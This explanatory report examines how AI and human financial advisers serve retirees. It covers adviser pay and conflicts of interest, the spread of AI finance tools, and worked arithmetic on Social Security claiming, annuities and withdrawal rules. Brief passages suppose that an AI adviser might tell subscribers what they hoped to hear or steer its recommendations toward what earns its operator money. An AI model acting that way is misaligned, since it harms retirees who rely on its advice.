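# Aligning AI Financial Advisers with the Interests of Retirees

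## Who advises retirees, and how they are paid

An AI adviser is any AI system that gives a person financial recommendations, whether or not the law treats it as an adviser. The term covers the automated services that have managed portfolios since about 2010, as well as language models, the systems that read and write text and power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People in or near retirement now ask these systems questions they would once have asked a financial planner, a bank or a relative. Aligning an AI adviser with retirees' interests means getting it to recommend what serves the retiree, even when the company that runs it would earn more if it recommended something else. Human advisers have had the same problem for much longer, and most of what researchers know about it comes from studying them.

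Much of a retiree's income depends on three decisions, known as claiming, annuitization and drawdown. Claiming means starting to draw a public pension. In the United States, workers can claim Social Security at any age from 62 to 70. The standard benefit comes at full retirement age, which is 67 for anyone born in 1960 or later. Claiming earlier reduces the monthly check for life, and waiting increases it. Annuitization means exchanging savings for a lifetime income. A retiree might pay an insurer $100,000, for example, and receive a monthly sum until death. Drawdown means gradually spending the remaining savings, which is hard to plan because nobody knows how long they will live or what markets will do. The decisions also interact, since someone who stops work at 64 and claims at 70 has to live on savings for six years.

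A 35-year-old who makes a bad investment has thirty years of wages to make up the loss, but a retiree usually has none. Suppose a 70-year-old has $400,000 and spends $20,000 of it a year, or 5%. If a bad product wipes out a quarter of the savings, the same $20,000 becomes 6.7% of what is left, and the money runs out years sooner. Some choices are also hard to reverse. Someone who claims Social Security has twelve months to withdraw the application and must repay the benefits. Someone who buys a life annuity typically has a few weeks to cancel, and can rarely get the money back after that.

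Journal of Accountancy's *Most retirees worry about savings — but few use financial advisers* quotes Deb Boyden of the asset manager Schroders as saying that retirees have "a fixed pool of assets and no second chances". In the firm's 2026 survey, 69% of US retirees were at least slightly concerned about not knowing how best to take income from their savings, and 58% did not know how long the savings would last.

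### Human advisers, robo-advisers and language models

Human advisers include financial planners, stockbrokers and insurance agents, and clients can learn little from the job title about who pays them. Roughly a third to two fifths of older Americans use an adviser. In the Schroders survey, 68% of retirees had none. In a 2026 poll by Gallup and the financial services firm Edward Jones, reported in Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, 70% of baby boomers (people born from 1946 to 1964, now all over 60) had sought financial guidance in the past year. Of those, 55% had used a professional adviser, which is about 39% of the generation. The yearly survey by the Employee Benefit Research Institute, a nonprofit, found that around four in ten retirees name an adviser as their most used source, down from 45% in 2025 (EBRI, 2026). ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that a significant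 number of workers and retirees in the same survey did not know where to turn for retirement guidance.

People who are already doing well financially are more likely to have used a human adviser. Gallup grouped its respondents by how well their finances support the life they want. Among those who had sought guidance, 60% of the "financially fulfilled" had worked with an adviser, compared with 14% of the "financially stressed". AI use was slightly higher among the stressed, at 21% compared with 15% of the fulfilled.

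A robo-adviser is an automated service that builds and manages a portfolio by fixed rules. The customer fills in a questionnaire about age, goals and tolerance for losses. The software uses the answers to choose a mix of funds and keeps the proportions steady as prices move. Two customers who give the same answers get the same portfolio. The service mainly covers investing, so a customer who wants to know when to claim Social Security often has to look elsewhere.

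A language model accepts that question, and nearly any other, in the user's own words. It has no fixed questionnaire, so its advice depends on the facts the user happens to mention or the model asks for. The operator is the company that deploys the model and sets its instructions. This may be the developer itself, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT, or a bank or brokerage that builds its own assistant on another company's model. The types of adviser overlap in practice. Some robo-advisers employ human planners, and human advisers already use AI to take notes and summarize information, according to Ortiz in *Retirement Savers and AI Advice*.

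### Who pays, and what the payment rewards

Financial advice earns money in seven main ways, and many firms combine several of them.

| Way of paying | How it works | Who often earns this way |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly fee | The client pays for the adviser's time | Some financial planners |
| Asset-based fee | The client pays a yearly percentage of the money the adviser manages | Many human advisers, most robo-advisers |
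| Commission | The product's provider pays the seller when a customer buys | Stockbrokers, insurance agents |
| Interest on clients' cash | The firm earns more on the client's uninvested cash than it pays the client | Brokerages, some robo-advisers |
| Subscription | The client pays a flat monthly or yearly charge | Operators of language models, some planners |
| Advertising | A company pays to appear in front of the user | Free websites and apps |
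| Referral fee | A company pays for each customer sent its way | Comparison sites, some apps and advisers |

An adviser has a conflict of interest when they earn more from advice that is worse for the client. For example, a hypothetical 66-year-old woman with $500,000 in savings is deciding between two options. She could spend $150,000 on a life annuity, or delay claiming Social Security until 70 and live on $100,000 of her savings in the meantime.

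An adviser who charges 1% a year on the assets in her account would collect $5,000 a year. The annuity would cut that by $1,500 a year, and the delay would eventually cut it by $1,000. This adviser does best if she claims now, buys no annuity and leaves everything in the account. An insurance agent on a 6% commission would collect $9,000 when she bought the annuity and nothing if she only put off claiming. The two advisers have opposite interests in the annuity, and neither gains from the delay. A planner who bills six hours at $300 an hour gets $1,800 whatever she decides, though the planner could earn more by billing more hours. If a robo-adviser keeps a tenth of her $500,000 in cash and earns two percentage points more on it than it pays her, it makes $1,000 a year from money that she might have been better off investing.

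None of this shows that any of these advisers would mislead her. The annuity may be right for her, in which case the agent earns a commission by selling her something that serves her interest. A client who knows about an adviser's conflict of interest can judge which choice the adviser's errors are likely to favor, and roughly how much money the adviser stands to gain from them.

Subscriptions seem to create fewer conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* lists the plan at $20 a month, so a subscriber pays $240 a year whether they claim Social Security at 62 or at 70. But the operator gains when subscribers renew, and people may renew more readily if the service tells them what they hoped to hear. The operator of a free plan has to cover its costs in some other way, and advertising and referral fees are the obvious candidates.

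A language model is not paid, so the conflict of interest is its operator's. That conflict can affect the model's recommendations, by design or by accident, through how the operator trains the model, the instructions it writes and the products it lets the model mention. This effect is called steering, which means a shift in recommendations caused by what earns the adviser or operator money.

### How many people ask AI about money

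Published estimates of the share of people who use AI for personal finance range from under a fifth to well over half, mostly because the polls sampled different groups and asked different questions.

The Gallup poll gives the lowest number, and news reports often state it too broadly. Of the people who had sought financial guidance from any source, 18% had used AI tools for it in the past year. Those people were three quarters of US adults, so the share of all adults is nearer 14%. According to The Commercial Record (2026), Gallup ran the poll in spring 2026 among adults aged 21 and over. Credit One Bank (2026) reports that 26% of US consumers had sought financial advice from an AI app or chatbot in the past year.

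The "around half" figures measure other things. A 2025 First National Bank of Omaha study, which a debt-relief company cites in Stacker's *More Americans are getting financial advice from AI* (2026), found that 46% had used tools like ChatGPT to help manage their money, which could include someone who once had a chatbot tidy up a budget. The accounting firm EY's figure for savings and investment decisions was 49%, but its survey was worldwide, according to InvestmentNews' *Half of investors now turning to AI for financial decisions* (2026).

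The highest estimate of how many people get financial advice from AI comes from the comparison site BestMoney, which surveyed 1,252 adults in November 2025. PLANADVISER's *Nearly Half of Adults Praise ‘Superior’ AI Finance Information* reports that 50% of them got such advice some of the time and another 29% most of the time. BestMoney found its respondents through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to answer surveys. People who earn money that way spend a lot of time online and are likely to use AI more than the general public. The sponsors also have commercial interests in the subject. BestMoney belongs to a marketing company that uses AI, and Edward Jones sells the services of human advisers. Gallup's figures are the most useful for studying retirees, because Gallup asked about guidance in the past year and split the answers by generation.

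Gallup found that 7% of baby boomers, who are over 60, had used AI for financial guidance, compared with about one in four millennials and Gen Z adults. If the 7%, like the 18%, counts only people who sought guidance, then about one in twenty of all boomers had used AI for it. Only 15% of boomers had at least some confidence in AI's expertise with money, while 79% of all US adults had that much confidence in financial advisers.

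More people are interested in AI financial services than use them. In *Navigating the World of AI*, a survey by AARP, the US membership organization for older people, 66% of adults aged 50 and over were interested in AI for fraud detection and financial planning. Because the survey asked about both services together, it doesn't show how many people want advice. Ortiz analyzed a 2024 survey by the FINRA Foundation, the investor-education arm of the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, and found that about one in five respondents was interested in financial advice from AI. Among people with retirement savings, interest was higher in those who were younger, had wrongly answered basic questions about inflation, interest and risk, had experienced fraud, or had taken loans or hardship withdrawals from their retirement accounts. Ortiz worries that the people most drawn to AI advice may also be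 the least able to absorb a loss.

### Linked accounts, and the step from advice to action

In the same spring as the Gallup poll, OpenAI began letting US subscribers to Pro, its expensive plan, link their financial accounts to ChatGPT, the largest chatbot. It announced the feature on May 15, 2026, in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), and said that more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about money. The links run through Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to apps, and reach more than 12,000 institutions. Quartz (2026) lists Schwab and Fidelity among them, two firms that hold a great many retirement accounts. ChatGPT can use the balances, transactions, investments and debts in linked accounts when it answers, but it cannot change anything in the accounts.

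The feature began as a preview for a small group, and OpenAI extended it to its $20 plan on June 25. By November, six months after the preview began, it was open to US users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT*. Users could also add their credit reports.

The design suits working households better than retired ones. OpenAI's examples cover budgets, subscriptions, debts, saving for a car and buying a home, but not claiming benefits, annuities or drawdown. A retiree can still ask about all three, but linked bank data leaves out much of what the answer depends on, such as the retiree's health, a spouse's earnings record and the benefit available at each age, unless the retiree types it in. Before launch, OpenAI tested the feature on a benchmark it built with help from more than 50 finance professionals. The default model at the time scored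 79 out of 100, with no separate result for retirement questions. According to the help page, ChatGPT is not a fiduciary or a registered investment adviser, and users are responsible for their own financial decisions.

Competitors have followed. Google's Gemini can analyze spending through Google Wallet, and on November 5 Anthropic began offering paying US subscribers a read-only feature with no sponsored recommendations (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*). Claude's version cannot see investment holdings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers*), so a retiree who asks it how fast to spend a portfolio has to describe the portfolio first.

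Because these products have read-only access, they can give advice but can't act on it. An AI agent can also take actions, such as filing a form or moving money. When an adviser only recommends, the retiree still has to call the insurer or complete the Social Security application, and someone may notice a mistake in the days before that happens. An agent can act without that delay, so the transaction may already have gone through by the time anyone notices the mistake.

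OpenAI wrote in May that it wants ChatGPT to help users take action as well as get answers. In one example, planned with partners such as the tax-software company Intuit, a user goes from a credit card recommendation to a submitted application without leaving the chat. Websites that compare credit cards commonly earn a referral fee at that point, but OpenAI's announcement gave no payment terms. Outside companies can add the ability to act even where a chatbot developer's own feature lacks it. Era, a personal finance company with a connector in Anthropic's directory of add-ons for Claude, advertises that users can turn financial goals into automated actions on their accounts.

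## How claiming, annuity and withdrawal choices are worked out

Judging an adviser's answer on claiming, annuities or withdrawals requires some idea of what a good answer would be. Much of that is arithmetic, and one invented household can illustrate most of it. A worker aged 62 has a full benefit of $2,000 a month, which is what Social Security would pay from the full retirement age of 67. The worker's spouse is also 62 and has a full benefit of $800 a month. They have $600,000 in savings and want to stop work now. The benefit figures below are before tax and in today's dollars, since Social Security payments rise with prices every year.

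### When to claim

The Social Security Administration's *Early or Late Retirement?* gives the monthly adjustments. A worker loses 5/9 of 1% of the full benefit for each month before full retirement age, up to 36 months, and 5/12 of 1% for each month beyond that. Waiting past full retirement age adds 8% a year, or 2/3 of 1% a month, until the credits stop at 70. For the worker in the example:

- Claiming at 62, which is 60 months early: 36 × 5/9% + 24 × 5/12% = 30% off, and $2,000 × 0.70 = $1,400 a month.
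- Claiming at 70, which is 36 months late: 36 × 2/3% = 24% more, and $2,000 × 1.24 = $2,480 a month.

The later check is 77% larger. The usual way to compare the two is to find the break-even age, when the total from the larger checks catches up. By 70, a worker who claimed at 62 has collected 96 payments of $1,400, or $134,400. From then on, a worker who waited until 70 collects $1,080 more each month. Dividing $134,400 by $1,080 gives 124 months, so the totals are equal a little after age 80. If the early claimer invests the checks, the break-even age rises to nearly 83 with a return of 2% a year above inflation, and to over 84 with a return of 3%.

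Counting both checks, the couple breaks even about three months later than the worker alone would. Once the worker has claimed, a spouse can receive up to half of the worker's full benefit. Half is $1,000 here, so this spouse qualifies for a $200 top-up on the $800. According to Next Avenue, a US website for older readers, claiming at 62 reduces a spousal benefit by 35%, compared with 30% for a worker's own. If both claim at 62, the spouse gets $560 plus a top-up of $130. If the spouse claims at 62 and the worker waits until 70, the spouse gets $560 for eight years and $760 after that.

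Waiting to claim Social Security works like fire insurance, which people buy even though most will never have a fire. It protects retirees against running short of money if they live a long time. A break-even calculation leaves this out because it compares only total benefits, and a dollar at 93 can matter far more than a dollar at 73. Congress intended those totals to be about the same for a worker at any claiming age, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security*. A couple who wait and then die at 75 have missed out on some money without ever running short, while a couple who claim early and live to 95 on smaller checks may have run out of savings at 85.

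A break-even calculation for one person also leaves out the surviving spouse. When one spouse dies, the other keeps the larger of their two benefits and loses the smaller, so the higher earner's claiming age determines the benefit of whichever spouse lives longer. If the worker waits until 70 to claim and then dies, the spouse receives $2,480 a month.

If the worker claims at 62, the survivor's benefit depends on a rule that people often describe as a guaranteed minimum. *Reduced WIB* (2023), part of the Social Security Administration's operating manual, limits a survivor to the larger of 82.5% of the worker's full benefit and what the worker would be receiving if still alive. In this household, those amounts are $1,650 (82.5% of $2,000) and $1,400, so a surviving spouse who has reached full retirement age gets $1,650. InvestmentNews' *Minimum Social Security benefit protects survivors* gives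 the same figure for the widow of a man who had been drawing $1,500.

The rule only sets a cap, though, and a survivor who claims early can get less. Someone who claims at 60, the earliest age for this benefit, would get 71.5% of the worker's full benefit, or $1,430. The amount rises with each month of waiting until it reaches the cap at about 62 years and nine months, after which waiting adds nothing. *The Widow(er)'s Limit Provision of Social Security* (2001), a working paper from the agency's research office, found that the cap was lowering benefits for 33% of the 8.1 million widowed beneficiaries. It also noted that these people had no formal say in the decision that reduced their income.

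The next table shows the total Social Security would pay the couple over their lives, with no interest. The spouse claims at 62 in every case.

| How long they live | Worker claims at 62 | Worker claims at 70 | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both die at 75 | $326,000 | $248,000 | $78,000 less |
| Worker dies at 75, spouse at 92 | $663,000 | $754,000 | $91,000 more |
| Spouse dies at 75, worker at 92 | $612,000 | $754,000 | $142,000 more |
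| Both die at 92 | $752,000 | $909,000 | $157,000 more |

In the second row, the worker dies more than five years before break-even, but waiting still brings the couple $91,000 more. The lower earner has less reason to wait. Shoven, Slavov and Wise (2017), in *Social Security Claiming Decisions*, point out that the gain from the lower earner's delay stops at the first death, while the gain from the higher earner's delay lasts until the second. The spouse in this household would gain by waiting only if both lived past about 80. A reasonable starting point is for the spouse to claim early and the worker to wait.

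Economists estimate that Americans lose a lot of money by claiming Social Security early. In *How Much Lifetime Social Security Benefits Are Americans Leaving on the Table?*, Altig, Kotlikoff and Ye (2022) studied workers aged 45 to 62 and concluded that more than 90% should wait until 70, but about 10% appear to do so. The median household's loss was $182,370 in the present value of lifetime discretionary spending. Among the poorest fifth, claiming at the best age would raise lifetime spending by a median of 15.9%. United Income, a wealth management firm, had earlier estimated the loss at $110,000 for the average household and $3.4 trillion in total, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Americans Sacrifice $3.4 Trillion by Claiming Social Security Too Soon*.

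Both estimates depend on the lifespans and interest rates that the researchers assumed, and interest rates have since risen. Shoven and colleagues (2017) gave historically low rates as one reason delay had become so valuable. The ten-year US Treasury yield was 4.85% by early December 2026 (Terzo, 2026, *He'll Wait Until Spring to Turn $300,000 Into a Lifetime Annuity*). The credit for waiting is still 8% a year, so the gain from delay is probably smaller now than those studies found, though the survivor still gets a share of it.

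Some people are still right to claim early. A single worker with a terminal illness has no spouse to protect and little chance of reaching 80. A worker with no savings who loses a job at 62 may have to choose between claiming and running up credit card debt. When Shoven and colleagues surveyed people who had claimed before full retirement age, the common reasons were that they had stopped work, needed the money, were in poor health or feared that Congress would cut benefits.

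Moderately poor health is a weaker reason to claim early than it sounds. Shoven and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with twice the average risk of death still gained from some delay, though those calculations were also made when interest rates were low. Many people lack the money to delay, but by another estimate they cite, one third to two thirds of people had enough retirement savings to cover two years between stopping work and claiming; the couple with $600,000 could cover eight years.

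In *Social Security Claiming Timing and Older Adults' Financial Wellbeing*, Rao and Lee compared people's actual claiming ages with the age that would have maximized their lifetime benefits. Those who claimed too early had less trouble with cash flow but significantly lower total wealth. Claiming early may have reduced their wealth, but it is just as plausible that people with little wealth had to claim early. In that case, an adviser who told them all to wait would have made some of them worse off.

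### What a lifetime income is worth

By waiting, the worker in effect buys an annuity from the government, giving up $134,400 of payments between 62 and 70 in exchange for another $1,080 a month for life. Insurers sell something similar for a lump sum. The standard way to value it is to take each future payment, multiply it by the chance that the buyer will be alive to receive it, and discount it for the interest that the money could have earned in the meantime. Adding up the results gives the expected present value:

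EPV = A × p₁/(1 + r) + A × p₂/(1 + r)² + A × p₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here A is the yearly payment, p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the buyer is alive after one and two years, and r is the yearly interest rate. The money's worth of an annuity is its expected present value divided by its price. A ratio of 0.90 means buyers get back 90 cents on the dollar on average.

Suppose the couple keep a third of their savings, $200,000, for an annuity. *How Much Does a $200,000 Annuity Pay Per Month?* (Caudill, 2026) lists the best quotes from October 2026. That sum bought $1,403 a month for a 65-year-old man, or $1,244 for a couple of that age, paid in full until both had died. Caudill runs a business that sells annuities. Quotes vary a good deal between insurers. For a man of 62, *Annuity Payout Rates*, a broker's survey from June 2026, gives a best offer of $642 a month per $100,000 and an average of $597.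 If he spent $200,000 and accepted the average offer instead of the best, he would receive $90 a month less for life and get nothing in return.

The next table shows the value of the 65-year-old man's $1,403 a month, or $16,836 a year. To keep it short, the table groups the payments into five-year blocks and treats each block as if it were paid at the midpoint of its five years. The rounded survival chances give him about 18 more years on average, close to the figure for US men of 65. The interest rate is the 4.85% Treasury yield.

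| Age | Chance of being alive | Value today of $1 paid then | Expected value of the payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–70 | 95% | $0.89 | $71,000 |
| 70–75 | 85% | $0.70 | $50,200 |
| 75–80 | 71% | $0.55 | $33,100 |
| 80–85 | 54% | $0.44 | $19,800 |
| 85–90 | 33% | $0.34 | $9,600 |
| 90–95 | 14% | $0.27 | $3,200 |
| 95–100 | 4% | $0.21 | $700 |
| Total | | | $187,600 |

The money's worth is $187,600 divided by $200,000, or about 0.94. With an interest rate of 6%, it falls to 0.85. For a healthier man who can expect to live 21 more years, it rises to about 1.07 at the Treasury rate. The insurer can still make a profit on that man, because it invests in corporate bonds that pay more than Treasuries. So when an adviser calls an annuity good or bad value, the client needs to know which interest rate and whose life expectancy the calculation used.

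Most annuities also pay a fixed number of dollars. If prices rise 3% a year, the couple's $1,244 will buy in 20 years what $689 buys today. Social Security benefits rise with prices, which makes waiting to claim a better buy than an annuity for many couples. Suppose the worker claimed at 62 and saved every $1,400 check, earning 2% a year above inflation. By 70 the fund would be worth about $146,000. At the October quotes for a couple aged 70, it would buy roughly $960 a month with no inflation protection. Waiting brings an extra $1,080 a month that rises with prices, or $830 for the spouse if the worker dies first.

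Some people nevertheless claim early and also buy an annuity from an insurer. *Leaving Big Money on the Table* (Bronshtein, Scott and colleagues, 2020) examines this combination. According to Shoven and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that many people claimed early while buying a retail annuity or taking a workplace pension as monthly income, and that most of them could have had more income for life by spending the lump sum first and claiming later. An adviser who recommends an annuity to someone about to claim at 62 should be able to explain why delaying the claim would not be a cheaper way to get the same income.

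### Why economists like annuities and most people decline them

The economic case for annuities goes back to Menahem Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). Yaari considered a person who does not know how long they will live, cares only about their own spending and can buy annuities at a fair price. Such a person should put all their savings into annuities.

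An annuity can pay survivors more than a bond because they share the money of those who die. Suppose a hundred people aged 80 each put $1,000 into a fund that earns 5%, and agree that whoever is alive in a year will share it. If five of them die, the remaining 95 split $105,000 and get about $1,105 each. A bond with the same 5% return would have paid each of them $1,050. The extra $55 compensates them for agreeing to give up their money if they died, and it grows with age because a larger share of the group dies each year.

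Yaari made strong assumptions, but Davidoff, Brown and Diamond (2005) showed in *Annuities and Individual Welfare* that much weaker ones are enough. The price need not be fair. An insurer could keep $20 of the $55 and survivors would still do better than with the bond. Full annuitization remains the best choice if the annuity pays survivors more than a comparable investment, the buyer places no value on money left over at death, and people can buy annuities whose payments match their spending needs. When the available annuities fit those needs badly, a person may want to annuitize only part of their savings, but some annuitization still usually makes sense.

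A retiree who tries to match an annuity's payments from his own savings can run out of money. In a November 2026 article, Terzo compared putting $500,000 into an annuity at 65 with putting it into Treasuries yielding 5%. If a man keeps the Treasuries and withdraws as much each month as the annuity would have paid, his money runs out at about 83, while the annuity would keep paying. Based on the survival chances in the table above, he has roughly an even chance of reaching that age.

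Yet few people choose to annuitize, which economists call the annuity puzzle. This is partly because some retirees want to leave money to their children, while the theory assumes they don't value what is left at death. Insurers can partly address this by guaranteeing at least ten years of payments. On Caudill's figures, the guarantee costs the 65-year-old man only $37 a month, but his children would still get nothing if he died after those ten years.

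Care costs are another good reason not to put most of one's savings into an annuity. A year in a US nursing home can cost more than $100,000, and someone who has exchanged most of their savings for $1,244 a month can't draw on that money to pay the bill. The illness that requires care may also shorten the buyer's life, reducing the total the annuity pays. Price matters most for people who are already sick, since they pay the same as healthy buyers for an income they expect to receive for fewer years.

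The couple in the example also have a lifetime income from Social Security, which will pay them a combined $3,240 a month if the worker waits until 70 to claim. If their essential bills come to $3,000 a month, an annuity would insure them against a risk that Social Security already mostly covers. If the bills come to $4,200, they could close the gap of about $1,000 a month by spending perhaps $150,000 on an annuity at 70, leaving the rest of their savings free.

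These reasons don't explain everyone's choice. Shoven and colleagues cite survey evidence that people would demand far more to give up a lifetime income than they would pay to buy the same one. The researchers who found this gap attribute it to difficulty with the calculation. A person who turns down an annuity may have weighed heirs and care costs carefully, or may just not know what $1,403 a month for life is worth, and an adviser has to ask to find out which.

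### How fast to spend the savings

The best-known withdrawal rule is to spend 4% of savings in the first year and then raise the dollar amount with inflation, whatever happens to the portfolio. The financial planner William Bengen proposed it in 1994, after checking how long savings would have lasted through past US markets. Rodeck, Kennedy and Fuscaldo (2022) argue in *The 4% Rule for Retirement Withdrawals Gets an Upgrade* that it needs modernizing. Bengen designed it for a 30-year retirement, and a couple who stop work at 62 may need their savings to last 35 years. Beren (2026) reports in *Uncomfortable Math* that the research firm Morningstar put the safe starting rate for 35 years at 3.5% in December 2025. On savings of $600,000, that is $21,000 in the first year instead of $24,000.

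A second approach is to withdraw only what the law requires. US tax law sets a minimum yearly withdrawal from most tax-deferred retirement accounts, starting at age 75 for people born in 1960 or later. The minimum is the account balance at the end of the previous year divided by a number from an official table. That number is 24.6 at 75, 16.0 at 85 and 12.2 at 90, so the required share rises from about 4% to about 8%. The rule exists to collect tax, and retirees may withdraw more or reinvest what they withdraw, but some use the minimum as a guide to spending.

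The third method is to work out a new payout every year. The couple pick an age by which they are willing to have spent everything, say 97, and an expected return, say 2% above inflation. Each January they calculate the level amount that would use up the current balance by then:

Payout = balance × r / [(1 + r) × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)]

With r at 0.02 and n, the number of years left, at 35, the first payout on $600,000 is about $23,500. That is close to the 4% rule's $24,000, and the two methods' payouts differ much only when markets rise or fall. In the next table, the couple lose 30% of their savings in the first year and earn 2% above inflation every year after that. All amounts are yearly, in today's dollars.

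| Rule | At 62 | At 63, after the loss | At 75 | When the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, rising with inflation | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 | Age 83 |
| Required minimum only | $0 | $0 | $21,700 | Never completely |
| New payout each year | $23,500 | $16,100 | $16,100 | Age 97, as planned |

Without the loss, the couple's savings would have lasted until 96 under the 4% rule. One bad year at the start takes away thirteen years of income, because they keep withdrawing the same amount from a much smaller balance and have less invested when prices recover. The same loss at 85 would do far less damage. The recalculated payout cannot run out early, but it immediately cuts what the couple can spend by nearly a third. Whether they can live with that depends on how much of their spending Social Security already covers.

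Fixed rules can also leave people living on too little. If the savings earned 5% above inflation every year, a couple following the 4% rule would reach 92 with about $919,000 in today's money, about one and a half times what they started with. Waiting for the required minimum is more extreme, because the couple would withdraw nothing for thirteen years. With a steady 2% return and no early loss, they would still have about $440,000 at 90. Shoven and colleagues note that many people who claim Social Security before full retirement age do leave their retirement accounts alone until they are legally required to withdraw. They preserve ordinary savings by giving up a larger inflation-proof income.

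Deciding in that order can leave a couple with less money than making the claiming and withdrawal decisions together. Suppose both spouses claim at 62. They get $2,090 a month from Social Security and take $2,000 from savings under the 4% rule, so they can spend $4,090. With a steady 2% return, the savings last until 96. Now suppose only the spouse claims at 62, the worker waits until 70, and they still spend $4,090 a month. They have to take $42,360 a year from savings for eight years, or 7% of the starting balance, which looks reckless by the 4% rule. From 70 they need only $10,200 a year, and at 96 they still have about $205,000.

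Waiting is still the better choice if their savings lose 30% in the first year. The savings then last until 84, a year longer than if both had claimed at 62, and Social Security continues to pay them $3,240 a month afterwards instead of $2,090. The plan is weakest around age 70, when that early loss would leave them only about $127,000 and a large medical bill or a new roof would be a strain. An adviser who considered only the withdrawal rate would probably have warned them against the plan, and one who considered only lifetime benefits might have missed how low the savings fall.

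### Which decisions can be undone

The couple can correct some mistakes years later and others only within days. Deferred annuities, which hold savings now and can pay an income later, fall in between. Shell warns buyers about surrender charges, the penalties for cashing out early, in *Annuity Payouts Are Topping 6%* (2026). Some of the fixed-rate contracts that Caudill lists allow withdrawals of 5% or 10%, and others allow none. The table gives typical periods for annuities because the actual periods vary by state and contract.

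| Decision | What the retiree can still do | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to claim Social Security | Claim in any later month; after full retirement age, also ask for up to six months of back payments | Credits for waiting stop at 70 |
| Claiming Social Security | Withdraw the application, once only, and repay everything that the worker and family have received | 12 months after benefits start |
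| Claiming, once those 12 months have passed | Suspend payments from full retirement age to earn credits, which would raise the worker's $1,400 to $1,736 by 70 | Age 70 |
| Buying an immediate life annuity | Cancel for a refund during the "free-look" period | Usually 10 to 30 days after receiving the contract |
| Buying a deferred annuity | Cancel during the free-look period, or cash out later and pay a surrender charge, often around 7% at first and falling each year | Charges commonly end after six to ten years |
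| Choosing a withdrawal rate | Spend less or more from the next month on, though money already spent is gone | Any time, subject to the required minimum from 75 |

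## How pay shapes the advice people give to retirees

The 62-year-old couple with $600,000 must decide whether the worker should claim Social Security now or wait until 70, and whether to spend $200,000 of their savings on an annuity or keep it invested. Three competent advisers could do the same calculations and still recommend different things, because the couple's choices affect how much each adviser earns.

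### A model of advice and pay

The economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani have built several models of advisers who care about both the client and the commission. In a simplified version, an adviser compares options A and B and recommends A if

w × (V_A − V_B) + (P_A − P_B) > 0

V is the adviser's estimate of what an option is worth to the client, and P is what the adviser earns from it. The weight w is the number of dollars the adviser would give up to make the client one dollar better off. Conscience and the fear of a complaint, a lawsuit or a lost client all raise w.

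The table gives the difference in pay, P_A − P_B, for three advisers whom the couple might consult.

| Choice | Adviser charging 1% of assets a year | Agent earning a 6% commission | Planner charging by the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker claims at 70 instead of 62 | Up to $1,344 a year less | Nothing, and less money left to sell to | No change |
| Couple buy a $200,000 annuity | $2,000 a year less | $12,000 at once | No change |

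The $1,344 is 1% of the total from the 96 checks of $1,400 that the worker gives up by waiting. The couple have to replace those checks from savings, so by 70 their account is up to $134,400 smaller before returns, and the adviser's 1% fee brings in less. After 70 the larger check lets the couple withdraw less, and the gap closes at about 83, the worker's break-even age if savings return 2% above inflation. By then the adviser has lost roughly $15,000 in fees, counting only the worker's own benefit.

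Suppose waiting is worth $50,000 to the couple. The adviser recommends it if w × $50,000 is more than $15,000, so w must be above 0.3. Even a fairly selfish adviser would have a w that high, but one who expects to retire or lose the couple as clients before they reach 83 has less reason to count the fees that come later.

Good advice about the annuity requires an adviser to give the client's interests more weight. If the couple buy it, an adviser who charges 1% loses up to $20,000 in fees over ten years. Suppose the annuity would be worth $15,000 more to the couple than keeping the money invested. An adviser who would lose the full $20,000 recommends it only if w is above 1.33, meaning that they value the client's dollar at more than 1.33 times their own. Now suppose that the couple are in poor health and the annuity would leave them $10,000 worse off. The agent earns $12,000 from the sale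 and recommends it if w is below 1.2. If both advisers valued the client's dollar exactly as much as their own, the first would fail to recommend the good annuity and the agent would recommend the bad one. The planner earns the same either way, so any w above zero is enough for them to give the right advice in both cases.

Clients who know about an adviser's conflict of interest can protect themselves. *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (Reuter and Schoar, 2024), a review of the research, describes a version of the Inderst and Ottaviani model with two kinds of customer. Wary customers pay a high fee up front to avoid biased advice later. Trusting customers believe the advice is unbiased, and firms exploit them through high commissions.

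### Commissions and variable annuity sales

Some of the most detailed evidence on commissions comes from variable annuities, which are insurance contracts that hold investment funds, often add income guarantees, and usually charge high fees. US households held more than $2.2 trillion in them in 2018. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2020) collected commission rates from insurers' regulatory filings and matched them to quarterly sales of 2,199 products between 2005 and mid-2020. Commissions averaged about 6% of the amount invested and ranged from 0% to over 10%. Yearly expenses ranged from 0.25% to 4.20% of the account.

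The insurer pays the commission, so a buyer choosing between two annuities with the same fees and features has no reason to care which one pays the broker more. Yet each extra percentage point of commission went with 18% higher sales. Annuities with yearly expenses one percentage point lower sold 42% more, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the broker collects a commission once and the buyer pays expenses every year. Over 15 years, at a discount rate of 8%, one point of yearly expenses costs the buyer 8.56% of the amount invested. Sales were therefore 4.9% higher (42% divided by 8.56) for each percentage point the buyer saved, and almost four times as sensitive to the broker's gain, at 18% per point.

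In the model, that would put w at a little over a quarter if brokers alone decided what people bought. But buyers avoid some expensive products on their own, so the brokers' w was probably lower.

Egan and colleagues tested whether annuities with high commissions sell better only because they have some attraction the data missed. They compared versions of the same annuity that held the same funds and offered the same benefits, but differed in fees, commission and how long the buyer had to keep the money in. The version with the higher commission still tended to sell better. A commission 2.13 points higher, a typical difference in this group, went with about 30% more sales.

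The products that paid brokers well also tended to be worse for buyers. Among annuities with similar features, each additional percentage point of yearly expenses was associated with 0.7 percentage points more commission. Annuities with fewer investment options and poorer returns also paid higher commissions. Egan and colleagues looked at brokerages owned by insurers, where they could tell roughly what the brokers were selling. At brokerages whose annuities were one standard deviation more expensive, clients filed 53% more annuity complaints per broker.

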